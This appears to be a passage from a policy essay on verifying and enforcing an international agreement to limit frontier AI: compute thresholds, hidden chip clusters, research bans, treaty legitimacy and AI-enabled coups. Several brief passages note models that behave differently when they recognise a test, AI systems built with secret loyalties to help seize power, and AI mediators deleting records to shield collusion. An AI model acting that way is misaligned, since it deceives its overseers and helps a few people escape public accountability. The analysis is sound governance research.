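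An AI could also help prepare the case to present to other governments. Iklé wanted evidence that the public would accept as authoritative and impartial. For each claim in an accusation, the AI could attach the supporting records, show who had handled them, give the most plausible innocent explanation and list the evidence that would rule it out. It could also produce versions that hide intelligence sources, and a second AI, built by another country, could check for mistakes. This might shorten the 4 days allowed for inspectors and the 7 days allowed for the council in the example above. If it halved both, governments would have about 11 days instead of 6 to notice the 100,000-chip run.

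Responses agreed in advance could save more time. A treaty might provide that inspectors visit within 24 hours if more than 1,000 chips are missing, and that licences lapse if the host refuses. Checking whether these conditions hold is a bounded task with a clear answer, so an AI could do it. Any automatic steps should be reversible, because most alarms will be false. In the earlier example, an inspector reading 10,000 jobs a month raised about 1,200 false alarms a year. If each one paused 1,000 chips for two days, at $2 per chip-hour, the pauses would cost about $115 million a year. The world's AI companies could pay that, but even one mistaken air strike would be unacceptable, so people should decide on any step that can't be reversed.

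AI can't supply the willingness to confront a great power. A government will think a response worthwhile if

p × s × H > C,

where p is the chance that the forbidden project leads to catastrophe, s is the chance that the response prevents this, H is the harm and C is the cost of responding, including retaliation. With p at 10%, s at 50% and H at 100, the left side is 5. If the response would cost 8, the government won't act, and a rival that makes the same calculation has nothing to fear.

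Better tools can change some terms in this calculation. A credible forecast may raise p, a precise list of targets may raise s, and an economic model may help identify sanctions that hurt the violator more than the countries imposing them. But if the violator has nuclear weapons, C may include a nuclear war, and analysis can't remove that risk. Governments also have to convince the violator beforehand that they will accept the harm to themselves. Iklé called this a "double sacrifice", meaning they must accept both higher military spending and the risk of a more intense arms race.

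### Is collective force a decisive act?

When Critch proposed that many institutions share the work of protecting the world, Yudkowsky asked what violence they would use on countries that refused. The MIRI draft answers this directly, and its answer includes destroying AI hardware, as the machines do in Yudkowsky's "burn all GPUs" scenario. The cooperative route may therefore seem only to postpone the decisive act and assign it to a group.

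Enforcement still differs from a decisive act because it targets a particular violator and ends when the violation does, whereas a decisive act targets everyone who might build dangerous AI, including people who have broken no rule. States that signed the treaty have agreed to the rule and to the consequences of breaking it. Whether others have the right to coerce a state that never agreed is a separate and harder question. Enforcement also doesn't need a powerful and possibly misaligned AI, because air forces can already destroy a data centre. Yudkowsky's argument for such an AI depends on widespread resistance, but a coalition led by the United States and China would face only a few isolated holdouts.

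Those differences mostly disappear if the violator is one of the two leading countries. Neither the United States nor China could force the other to stop without risking a nuclear war. An agreement between them would have to rest on licences, the threat of limited sabotage, and each side's belief that the other also fears the outcome. If those failed, the honest side could accept the risk, start its own forbidden project, or look for a technology that could disarm its rival without a war. The last option is a decisive act in Yudkowsky's sense, and a government would be considering it with very little time left.

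Under MAIM, every major power can stop the others' projects, so a decisive act by any one of them is less likely to succeed. But MAIM doesn't remove the danger the way a decisive act is supposed to, because each attack delays one project and the attackers have to be ready to attack again the next year.

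## Does monitoring survive as dangerous AI becomes cheaper to build?

An agreement that can stop a forbidden training run this year may fail to stop the same run in five years, because the run will need fewer chips. Compute limits work only while dangerous models need so much compute that it is hard to hide. Daley therefore defends training compute as a near-term warning sign but not as a permanent measure of danger.

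### Four ways a threshold loses its grip

Better algorithms and training data let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. It took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does far better on a widely used knowledge test, so a limit on training compute, set in FLOP, would apply equally to both models.

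Chips also get cheaper. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 30% a year, so a fixed budget buys almost three times as much after four years. An agreement that tracks every new chip could prevent hidden projects from getting most of this gain.

Distributed training spreads one run over many sites, each small enough to escape the rules. The MIRI draft lets anyone keep 16 H100s unregistered, and 63 sites of that size have the computing power of a cluster of 1,000. Slow connections between sites make this difficult. For the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, one full exchange of corrections takes 27 minutes at one gigabit per second, so 20,000 exchanges would take about a year. But if each site could train by itself for 500 steps between exchanges, the run would need only 40 exchanges, which would take 18 hours. *The Closing Window*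 (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that leading companies and smaller groups keep publishing more efficient methods of distributed training.

The fourth way is to add capability after the main training run. "Reasoning" models do better when they compute for longer before answering, and Daley warns that this can add new abilities without new training. Developers can also fine-tune a model by training it further on a narrower set of examples. Epoch AI lists a 2023 estimate that a single improvement made after training usually raises performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30. At the top of that range, one improvement would make a model trained just below MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP perform like one trained with about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

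A developer can also copy a stronger model's abilities by training a smaller model on its answers, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Distillation spreads existing abilities, so it depends on access to a strong model.

AISI estimated in mid-2026 that the best openly downloadable models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones in cyber skills, so good teacher models are easy to get. As long as companies keep improving their models and some keep publishing them, the cheapest way to get a dangerous model is to wait and download it. A limit on hidden training therefore achieves little unless the agreement also stops such releases. The agreement also has to cover nearly every country. Scher and colleagues think that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese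 company caught up, and that a pause by only the United States and China might last a couple of years.

### How fast does the compute requirement fall?

The older standard estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 3 times a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reached it with models from 2012 to 2023 and a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's errors from its number of parameters, N, and the amount of training text, D. The paper assumes that better methods make a model behave as if both were larger:

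effective N = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and effective D = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀)),

where Y is the year, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the rates that best fit the data. The uncertainty is large. A later calculation with updated data gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year.

That estimate covers only pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test results, which also reflect some of the later training. They fitted 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, to a single scale of capability, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They then assumed that

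capability = k × log(compute) + b,

where b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data, and k for how much capability extra compute buys. Suppose that b rises by 0.4 a year. If ten times more compute adds 0.5 to capability, a year's progress is worth 10^(0.4 ÷ 0.5), or about 6 times the compute. If ten times more compute adds only 0.25, the same progress is worth 40 times.

The result depends heavily on k, which Ho and colleagues estimated from just 12 models in Meta's Llama series. Their main estimate was a factor of 6 per year, with a range of 2 to 50. Two other methods in the same paper gave 10 and 20.

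MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method. For each of 13 levels on a capability index, it takes the first model to reach that level and each later model that did so with less training compute than any before it. The slope of a line through these models shows how fast the compute needed to reach that level fell. For 2023 to 2025, the median slope was a 16-fold drop per year, and an average weighted toward the better-documented levels was about 60-fold.

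The individual slopes ran from 2 to 30,000 times a year. The highest came partly from Grok 3, a model that used an enormous amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with perhaps a tenth as much, but it is implausible that algorithms improved tenfold in that week. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic argued that such a wide spread shows that the method is unreliable. But he expected the compute needed for one high score to fall about 13-fold over the next year, which is much closer to 16 than to 3. The post's overall estimate is 20, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 200.

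The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. The figure of 3 leaves out everything developers do after pre-training. The figures of 16 and 60 apply to developers who are catching up, who can distil from stronger models and already know the goal is possible. Those two figures may also be too high, because developers tune newer models to do well on popular tests and recent models use more compute to answer each question, which the method ignores. Epoch AI's best guess is 10× a year, with a likely range of 2× to 50×, but it calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

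Which rate applies to a treaty depends on when the treaty starts. If governments stop training before anyone has built a dangerous model, a secret project has none to copy, so the lower rates are a better guide. If a dangerous model already exists and its answers or parameters leak, the catch-up rates apply, though a project that stole the parameters wouldn't need to train anything.

### A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips

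Assume that a dangerous capability takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today. Nobody knows the real figure, and this one serves only to show how the arithmetic works. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips, at the speed used earlier, yields

1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year,

about one eightieth of the requirement. If efficiency improves g times a year, a one-year run on this cluster becomes enough after ln 80 ÷ ln g years. The table also gives the times for the 16 chips that the MIRI draft lets anyone keep, and for a single chip.

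| Efficiency gain per year | 1,000 chips | 16 chips | 1 chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.0 years | 7.7 years | 10.3 years |
| 6 times | 2.4 years | 4.7 years | 6.3 years |
| 16 times | 1.6 years | 3.1 years | 4.1 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 2.1 years | 2.8 years |

The owner can finish sooner by waiting slightly longer for better algorithms and then training for less time. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, the 1,000-chip project can finish in 5.0 years at the earliest, after an 11-month run. If they become 60 times as efficient each year, it can finish in 1.7 years, after a three-month run. Faster progress also leaves other governments less time to find the run and respond.

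The example favors monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 chips, which would have only an 8-fold gap to close. That would take 1.9 years if the gap shrank 3-fold a year, and six months if it shrank 60-fold a year. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would have no gap to close. If the dangerous capability took 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 10²⁷, the gap for 1,000 chips would also be 8-fold.

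### Would progress slow if governments banned large experiments?

The table is based on the assumption that algorithms keep improving at the same rate after an agreement, which may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of the measured progress came from larger training runs rather than a steady supply of new ideas. It reports that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times more efficient than the older LSTM in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times more efficient in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. If that trend continued up to 10²³ FLOP, the combined gain from the transformer and later improvements would be more than 20,000-fold.

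On this account, most of the gain came from two changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Companies got more out of both each year because their training runs kept growing. If a treaty stopped that growth, much of the yearly improvement should stop too. But the largest experiments behind this result used 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the paper extrapolates the trend to runs 100,000 times larger.

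Better data is a rival explanation, and a ban on large training runs would do less to stop data from improving. Developers now filter their training text carefully and use stronger models to write more of it. Epoch AI thinks both explanations matter, but that better data more easily accounts for recent progress, because models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute.

Small experiments would also continue. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, each took fewer than 8 H100s to develop. Scher also reports practitioners' complaints that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones. A ban would probably leave researchers with plenty of ideas but few ways to find out which ones work at scale. The hidden cluster could test some of them,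 since it could complete twelve runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, but it couldn't train its final model at the same time.

If a ban on large runs alone cut progress from 6-fold a year to 2-fold, the 80-fold gap would take 6.3 years to close instead of 2.4. This delay would be a large benefit, but the evidence for it is disputed.

### Lower limits and more chips

Better algorithms are also a problem at declared sites, because a training run within the legal limit may eventually produce a dangerous model. If such a model takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today, as assumed above, MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP leaves a thousandfold margin. That margin would last 6.3 years if algorithms became 3 times more efficient each year, and 1.7 years if they became 60 times more efficient each year. The proposals that set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP would start with no margin.

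Governments could preserve the margin by lowering the limit every year. Dividing it by 3 each year would bring MIRI's limit down to 10²² FLOP in a little over four years, and dividing it by 16 would do so in 20 months. Three chips can complete a training run of that size in about 100 days. The draft currently lets anyone train at that scale without permission, so inspectors would have to start reading the code and data of universities and small companies that pose no danger. Each reduction would also reopen the negotiations, and Daley expects political fights over when a gain in efficiency has made the agreed limit obsolete.

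Lowering the limit doesn't help monitors find hidden clusters, which are already illegal. To find them, monitors have to look at smaller and smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. A hidden site of that size could pass as an ordinary business, since millions of businesses use as much electricity. For cooling, it needs only packaged air conditioning, which 43% of American commercial buildings have. Inspectors would have to enter a great many buildings whose owners have nothing to do with AI.

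Tracking new chips helps because the hidden stock can then only shrink as chips fail, but the added delay is small. If a tenth of the hidden chips failed each year and the computing needed to build dangerous AI fell by two-thirds each year, the 1,000-chip project would need 4.4 years instead of 4.0.

Barnett suggests several measures against small and scattered clusters. Governments could discourage direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, who would rent computing from large data centres instead, but this would give a few cloud companies more power over everyone who uses AI. Governments could also limit the memory of unregistered clusters. A model with 100 billion parameters typically needs about 1.6 terabytes of memory to train, slightly more than 16 H100s have, although engineers can reduce this. Internet providers could look for traffic that resembles distributed training, but a skilled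 group might disguise it, and the search would expose other customers' traffic to inspection.

Scher and colleagues would not extend monitoring to home computers, because they doubt it is possible and think it would be wrong to try. If building a dangerous model ever takes only a gaming computer, limits on compute will have failed.

### Restricting research

The remaining option is to slow algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues dislike banning research but see no alternative, partly because progress sometimes comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the older rate. A regime that had planned for steady progress would have little warning of the next such jump.

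Scher lists 28 ways to verify or support a ban on such research. Eight target secret projects, including whistleblowing, interviews, international search warrants and sting operations. Twelve apply to declared organisations such as OpenAI. Five check what declared chips are doing, and three try to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. He deliberately doesn't specify what research a ban should cover.

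Scher has the most confidence in whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work for detecting secret projects. Governments could pay for information, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the money it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

In declared organisations, an AI could read all the research code and report only possible violations. This is a bounded task, but it has the same weaknesses as any AI inspection that relies on files supplied by the host. Inspectors could also check every training run on a monitored cluster for unfamiliar methods. A secret laboratory that had found a better algorithm then couldn't use it on a large declared cluster, although it could still use it on its own hidden chips.

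Inspectors can also test models regularly. If an agreement has frozen both compute and research, new models should stop getting better, so an unexplained improvement is a reason to investigate. Testing works only on models that inspectors can obtain, and some models now behave differently when they recognise a test.

Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of about 8 chips, so the early stages of research would mostly escape detection. Inspectors would also struggle to prove that somebody had improved the training data. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem and is unsure how well governments could verify a ban.

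But a ban doesn't have to catch everyone to slow progress. Scher guesses that criminal penalties, stigma and the loss of investment would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If the rate of progress fell in proportion, then at 10% of the effort a 6-fold yearly improvement would become a 1.2-fold one, and the 80-fold gap would take 24 years to close instead of 2.4. The effect could be much smaller, since the best-funded secret projects would be the last to stop.

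AI could undo much of this benefit. A ban on research is easier to enforce when people do the research because, by Scher's estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to the most advanced models. Copies of an AI researcher would be harder to monitor, since they don't resign, talk to journalists or need visas. If a model can do the research alone, a secret project needs only the model and some unmonitored chips. Scher expects AI to be doing a substantial share of the research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. He therefore wants governments to prevent the development, or at least the spread, of models that can automate research. Among other measures, he suggests limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training data, which would also make the model less useful to ordinary programmers.

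Research restrictions intrude on people more than any limit on chips does. The treaty text on the If Anyone Builds It website would let an international agency interview researchers and monitor where they work and where they are. These powers would cover people who once worked on a banned topic or now work on a related one, even if they had broken no rule. If two inspectors spent half a day a year with each of 20,000 researchers, the interviews would take 20,000 inspector-days a year, more than the IAEA's inspectors spent in the field in 2023. Scher warns that governments could use some of these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate science.

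Even so, an agreement meant to last decades seems to need some version of them, because at any published rate of progress, a limit on compute alone lasts years at best. That may be enough for Amodei, who hopes to gain a year or two, but it is far less than MIRI wants.

### Preparing defences

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2024) that efficiency also helps the developers with the most compute. They distinguish an access effect, by which more people can reach a given level of capability, from a performance effect, by which everyone can get more from the compute they have. If a company has 100 times as much compute as a small group and efficiency triples each year, the group reaches the company's present level in about four years, but by then the company has advanced further. The company will therefore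 usually discover a dangerous capability first, and society has those four years to prepare before the capability becomes widespread. If efficiency improves 16-fold each year, society has 20 months.

Pilz, Heim and Brown want leading developers to test their models for new dangers and tell governments what they find, so governments can build defences in time. For example, a company whose model finds security flaws could give the model first to the people who maintain hospital and power-station software. This is less intrusive than the other replies, since nobody has to search buildings or follow researchers. It does require spending money and disclosing what the leading models can do.

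Under a halt, however, honest developers are not allowed to use better algorithms to train stronger models, while a secret project might get the full benefit of them. The argument therefore applies better to an agreement that slows the leading developers than to one that stops them. Defenders could still use existing models during a halt, and they would have more time to repair software or screen orders for dangerous DNA.

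Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, possibly including biological weapons, are much cheaper than any defence against them. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have the tools before the defences are ready. Scher and colleagues also expect a superintelligence to invent kinds of attack that nobody has prepared for. Their objection is strongest for superintelligence. When people misuse a less capable model, imperfect defences can still prevent many deaths, and they keep working after a compute limit has failed.

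### Signs that a regime is near its end

Barnett thinks governments may recognise the point of no return only after they have passed it, because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or what a model will be able to do until it has been trained. He sorts the dangers by how easily governments could reverse them. A state that refuses inspections may change its mind, and governments could, with difficulty, find scattered chips again. But they almost certainly couldn't erase knowledge of an algorithm or recall a dangerous model after its release.

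Some developments should still count as warning signs. The most serious is a model that can do AI research without people, because it would make limits on researchers much less effective and require governments to monitor inference as well as training. Running a model takes so few chips that monitors would have to watch far smaller clusters. Other warning signs are a successful large training run over ordinary internet connections, a rise in the number of chips that nobody can trace, and unexplained improvement in the models that inspectors test.

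The parties could also calculate how long their margin will last and agree in advance to act once that is less than the time they need to negotiate stricter rules. Suppose they need two years. If efficiency improves 6 times a year, a dangerous model has to take at least 36 times as much compute as a hidden cluster could supply in a year. If efficiency improves 16 times a year, it has to take at least 256 times as much. The 80-fold gap in the example would still leave them enough time at the lower rate, but they would already be too late at the higher one.

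## Is the cooperative route legitimate, and who could abuse its tools?

Under an agreement that keeps lowering its limits, inspectors will eventually enter universities and small companies, and officials will question researchers who have broken no rule. Many of these people will live in countries that had no part in writing the terms, and they may reasonably ask who has the right to impose those terms on them. Governments and engineers who think an agreement is illegitimate also have more reason to evade it and less reason to report others who do.

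### Four tests

In their influential paper *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane call an institution legitimate if it has the right to rule. This means that its officials are morally justified in making rules and trying to get people to comply, and that those people have a reason to comply even with particular rules they dislike. This standard is less demanding than justice, so a legitimate institution can still treat some people unfairly.

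Buchanan and Keohane think that state consent, the traditional reason a treaty binds the states that ratify it, isn't enough to make an institution legitimate. Many governments don't represent their people, and a weak state may sign because a powerful one leaves it no real choice. Buchanan and Keohane want democratic states to keep consenting over time. They also require that an institution respect basic human rights, do what it claims to do, and provide benefits that states couldn't otherwise get. Outsiders need enough information to judge all this and to challenge the way the institution answers for its actions.

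Four tests follow from their account and from a common principle in democratic theory, that people whom a decision affects should have a say in it:

- Consent: those whom the rule binds have agreed to it and could have refused.
- Accountability: somebody outside the deciding body can get the facts and penalise or replace the people who decided.
- Contestation: a person or state wrongly accused can have the decision reviewed, and the parties can undo a policy that fails.
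- Voice: people who bear the effects get a hearing, even if the rule doesn't bind them directly.

In an emergency, governments tend to neglect ways for people to contest their decisions. In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a supporter of terrorism, and states froze his assets. He had no independent body to appeal to. In 2008 the European Union's highest court annulled the EU's freeze because Kadi hadn't seen the evidence against him and couldn't defend himself. In 2009 the UN created an ombudsperson to review such cases, and in 2012 it took Kadi off the list. An AI inspectorate could put a company on a similar list because the inspectorate's software had misread a log.

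### Four cases

| | Consent | Accountability | Contestation | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company disables its rivals' chips | none | to its owners and, in theory, its home courts | almost none once the chips are gone | none |
| One state does so | from its own voters at most | to its own voters and courts | in its own courts, mainly for its own citizens | none for foreigners |
| The US and China agree on limits and impose them on others | from two governments | mainly to each other | each can object, but other states can't | only by invitation |
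| A broad treaty sets up an inspectorate | from the states that ratify | to members, through the budget and reviews | through appeals, if the treaty provides them | through governments |

The company fails all four tests, however good its intentions. A court could order it to stop, but a company whose AI can disable every rival's chips may be able to ignore the order. By Critch's argument, merely planning such an act also makes rivals race harder.

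A democratic state at least has elections and judges, though they do little for foreigners. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports a much milder version of this case. The United States tightened its chip rules in November, and the foreign countries whose data centres the change covers had no vote on it. But withholding chips is easier to reverse than destroying them, and the next administration could lift the restrictions.

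A US-China agreement is cooperative, but it can still fail some of the same tests. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports a UN panel's finding that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. The two could therefore restrain most large-scale training by themselves. But they have only about a fifth of the world's population, and Chinese citizens can't vote their government out. If the two countries forbid a Kenyan university to train a model, it makes little difference to the university whether one foreign government made the decision or two. The main advantage over one country acting alone is that each power can refuse, so neither can easily use the agreement to dominate the other.

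A broad treaty is more legitimate, but only if its terms support that. The MIRI draft gives vetoes to the United States and China, so the two strongest members could refuse inspections that the others would accept. The draft's strict withdrawal terms make cheating harder, but they also weaken the claim that members stay because they still consent.

Some arrangements fall between these cases. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that in mid-November the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on securing the supply chains behind AI. China has its own project, a World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries had signed its founding agreement by the summer. A supply-chain club has the consent of its members but not of the countries whose suppliers it replaces.

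### What the other states want

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway published an appeal for international control of the most advanced AI models. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories: leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Kazakhstan and Singapore, but not the United States or China.

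The signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also want UN members to consider an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared this institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

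These demands would give other states more voice and make companies more accountable. However, Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the declaration is not binding and does not specify which thresholds would trigger action. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that the declaration also does not explicitly call for a slowdown.

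The signatories also insist that oversight must not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. Organisers collected over 1,500 written submissions before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group in these submissions to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A treaty that offers only safety may therefore disappoint many of the governments whose support it needs.

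The Tribune's opinion article *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) argues against leaving AI rules to Washington and Beijing. The two have a channel for reporting AI incidents but no shared definition of an incident, and the article warns that talks about strategic stability could turn into rules for everyone else. It urges India to help define "incident" and "capability threshold" before the two powers settle the terms between themselves. India, Japan, South Korea and Britain were missing from the original list of signatories, so the group can't claim to speak for every state outside the channel. Several signatories, such as the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, aren't democracies, which weakens their consent by Buchanan and Keohane's standard.

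Nine more countries signed soon after the launch, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. Leaders from 31 countries joined an online meeting in October, and experts will now discuss possible international mechanisms, as Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* reports. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a pilot in which countries share reports of failures and near misses, as airlines do.

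France then asked companies to sign as well. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, published on 9 November 2026, the signatories declare that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Six countries and ten AI companies backed it, including OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google or Meta, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. France obtained commitments from leading American developers without the American government, though it isn't clear who would enforce them.

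Other states have more leverage than their 10% share of computing power suggests. The Netherlands, which signed both declarations, is home to the chip-machine maker ASML, so the United States and China will need Dutch help if they want to track every new chip.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began as an agreement between two rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, which presented identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva in August 1967. The treaty allows nuclear weapons only to states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire them and must accept inspections that the five need not accept.

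In return, the others got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that all parties would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. They had pressed for both during the talks. The promise has no deadline and no penalty for breaking it. The number of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but all five countries still have them. India never joined, and in 1998 its envoy Jaswant Singh attacked the arrangement as "nuclear apartheid". Ten years later, the countries that control nuclear exports agreed to trade with India anyway.

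The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does well on consent, since nearly every state has joined. It does much worse on accountability, because nobody can penalise the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises for keeping their weapons. Even so, it has probably helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states down to nine, and many members without nuclear weapons would rather have an unequal treaty than no treaty.

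A freeze on AI training could create a similar divide, because American and Chinese companies own most of the strongest models and would keep them. MIRI's draft is more equal than the nuclear treaty in one important way, since its training limits and inspections apply to the United States and China too. The exchange could also be more precise. Suppose that the treaty set aside 1% of the world's 20 million frontier chips for the 150 or so countries without an AI computing hub. Each would get the use of about 1,300 chips. At two answers per chip per second, as in the earlier example of a model with 100 billion parameters, that would supply

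1,300 × 2 × 86,400 ≈ 225 million answers a day.

The chips would run only existing models, so sharing them needn't weaken the training limit. The treaty could release the other members from some of their duties if the chips didn't arrive, but the nuclear treaty has no such provision.

### Cartels and coups

The tools that help states keep an agreement can also help people conspire against the public. Forethought gives price-fixing, crime rings and coup plots as examples.

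A cartel has the same weakness as an arms-control treaty, because each member can gain by cheating in secret. Suppose two companies agree to keep prices high and each earns $10 million a month. A company that secretly undercuts the other earns $18 million a month until the other finds out, after which both earn $4 million. If discovery takes six months, the cheat earns

6 × 18 + 6 × 4 = $132 million

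in a year, more than the $120 million it would earn by keeping the deal. Now suppose that an AI auditor reads both companies' invoices and reports the cheating after one month. The cheat earns 18 + 11 × 4 = $62 million, so neither company cheats and their customers keep paying too much.

Cartels also fail because insiders expose them. In the 1990s Mark Whitacre, an executive at the American company Archer Daniels Midland, secretly recorded meetings for the FBI in which rival producers fixed the price of lysine, an animal feed additive. If an AI handled such talks and then deleted its records, fewer people would have anything to report.

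Plans to slow AI down risk enabling collusion, because competing companies would have to agree on how fast to improve their products. Forethought names collusion between AI companies against the rest of society as one of the main dangers. Officials could attend the talks and publish the terms, which would make it harder for the companies to also agree privately on prices.

People planning a coup have to approach possible allies, any of whom may report them. If they need 40 officers and each approach has an independent 5% chance of exposure, the plot has about a 13% chance (0.95⁴⁰) of staying secret. An AI matchmaker could ask each officer confidentially and reveal the names only once 40 had agreed. The mediator described earlier protects a government's private acceptance of a draft treaty in the same way.

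Better coordination could also help the opponents of a coup. Small groups with a clear shared interest already find it easier to organise than the general public does, so making coordination easier might help the public more. Forethought doesn't claim to know whether it would help the people planning a coup more than their opponents.

### Inspectors who become spies

Inspectors have misused treaty access before. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspection mission in Iraq to listen to Iraqi communications. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports helped discredit the mission. At the end of that year the UN replaced it with a new body whose inspectors were UN employees rather than staff on loan from their governments.

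A government could also turn an AI inspection system on its own citizens. To check whether a data centre trained a forbidden model, an AI inspector may need logs of what the centre's customers ran. Just by asking the inspector a different question, an official might learn from the same logs which newspaper used a model to analyse leaked files, or which students had it translate a banned book.

Structured transparency limits what information leaves an inspected building, and it helps prevent abuse if no government can alone change the question an inspection answers. If two rival governments had approved an inspection program, both would have to approve any new question. One of them may object to a question used to spy on journalists, or at least to the other side gaining from it. A purely national monitoring system lacks this check. The risk of abuse also grows as monitors turn to smaller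 computing clusters, because these belong to more people.

Complete privacy also has risks, as Forethought notes about AI assistants that introduce people with matching interests. If too many people can see the data, companies and governments can use it for surveillance, but if nobody can, criminals can find each other undetected. Forethought suggests filters that control who can see which data, but admits that it doesn't know the best solution.

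### One authority with the only advanced AI

Some plans go beyond monitoring. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. This would end the race, but no rival could resist whoever gained control of the consortium.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains why this would be more dangerous than control of an ordinary agency. People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to obey them. AI systems could do much of that work, and their developers could build in secret loyalties. Someone trying to seize power would gain less from controlling an inspectorate that only checks declarations, but they would also have reason to steal a master key to the licences on everyone's chips.

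One safeguard is to divide control of the authority's strongest AI. Suppose five states each hold a key, and each key has an independent 10% chance of falling into the hands of people who would misuse it. If any three keys are enough to use the AI, the chance that the wrong people hold at least three is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single key. Requiring all five would reduce it to one in 100,000, but then any one state could block every legitimate use. The chances aren't really independent, since one coalition or one hidden flaw could compromise several key holders at once.

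In 1946, the American Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed that an international authority own the world's dangerous nuclear plants and spread them among countries, so that a state that seized the plants on its territory wouldn't have a monopoly. An AI authority could likewise divide its chips among several countries, but it would also have to protect the model itself, which a thief can copy in minutes. MIRI's approach, in which nobody trains the more powerful system, avoids most of this problem.

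### Building only some versions

Forethought argues for speeding up only the versions of coordination tools that are more likely to protect people than to help someone dominate them. The benefits could be very large, and the world may need some of these tools to get through the arrival of powerful AI safely. Forethought also thinks somebody will almost certainly build them anyway. Careful developers who start early can influence which versions appear, how seriously people take the risks, and how quickly access becomes widespread.

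Forethought sees little potential for misuse in open facilitation, where an AI summarises a group's views and everyone can read the result. It also likes software that searches a constitution or treaty for weaknesses. A would-be autocrat could use such software to look for loopholes, so Forethought wants it to be transparent and widely available.

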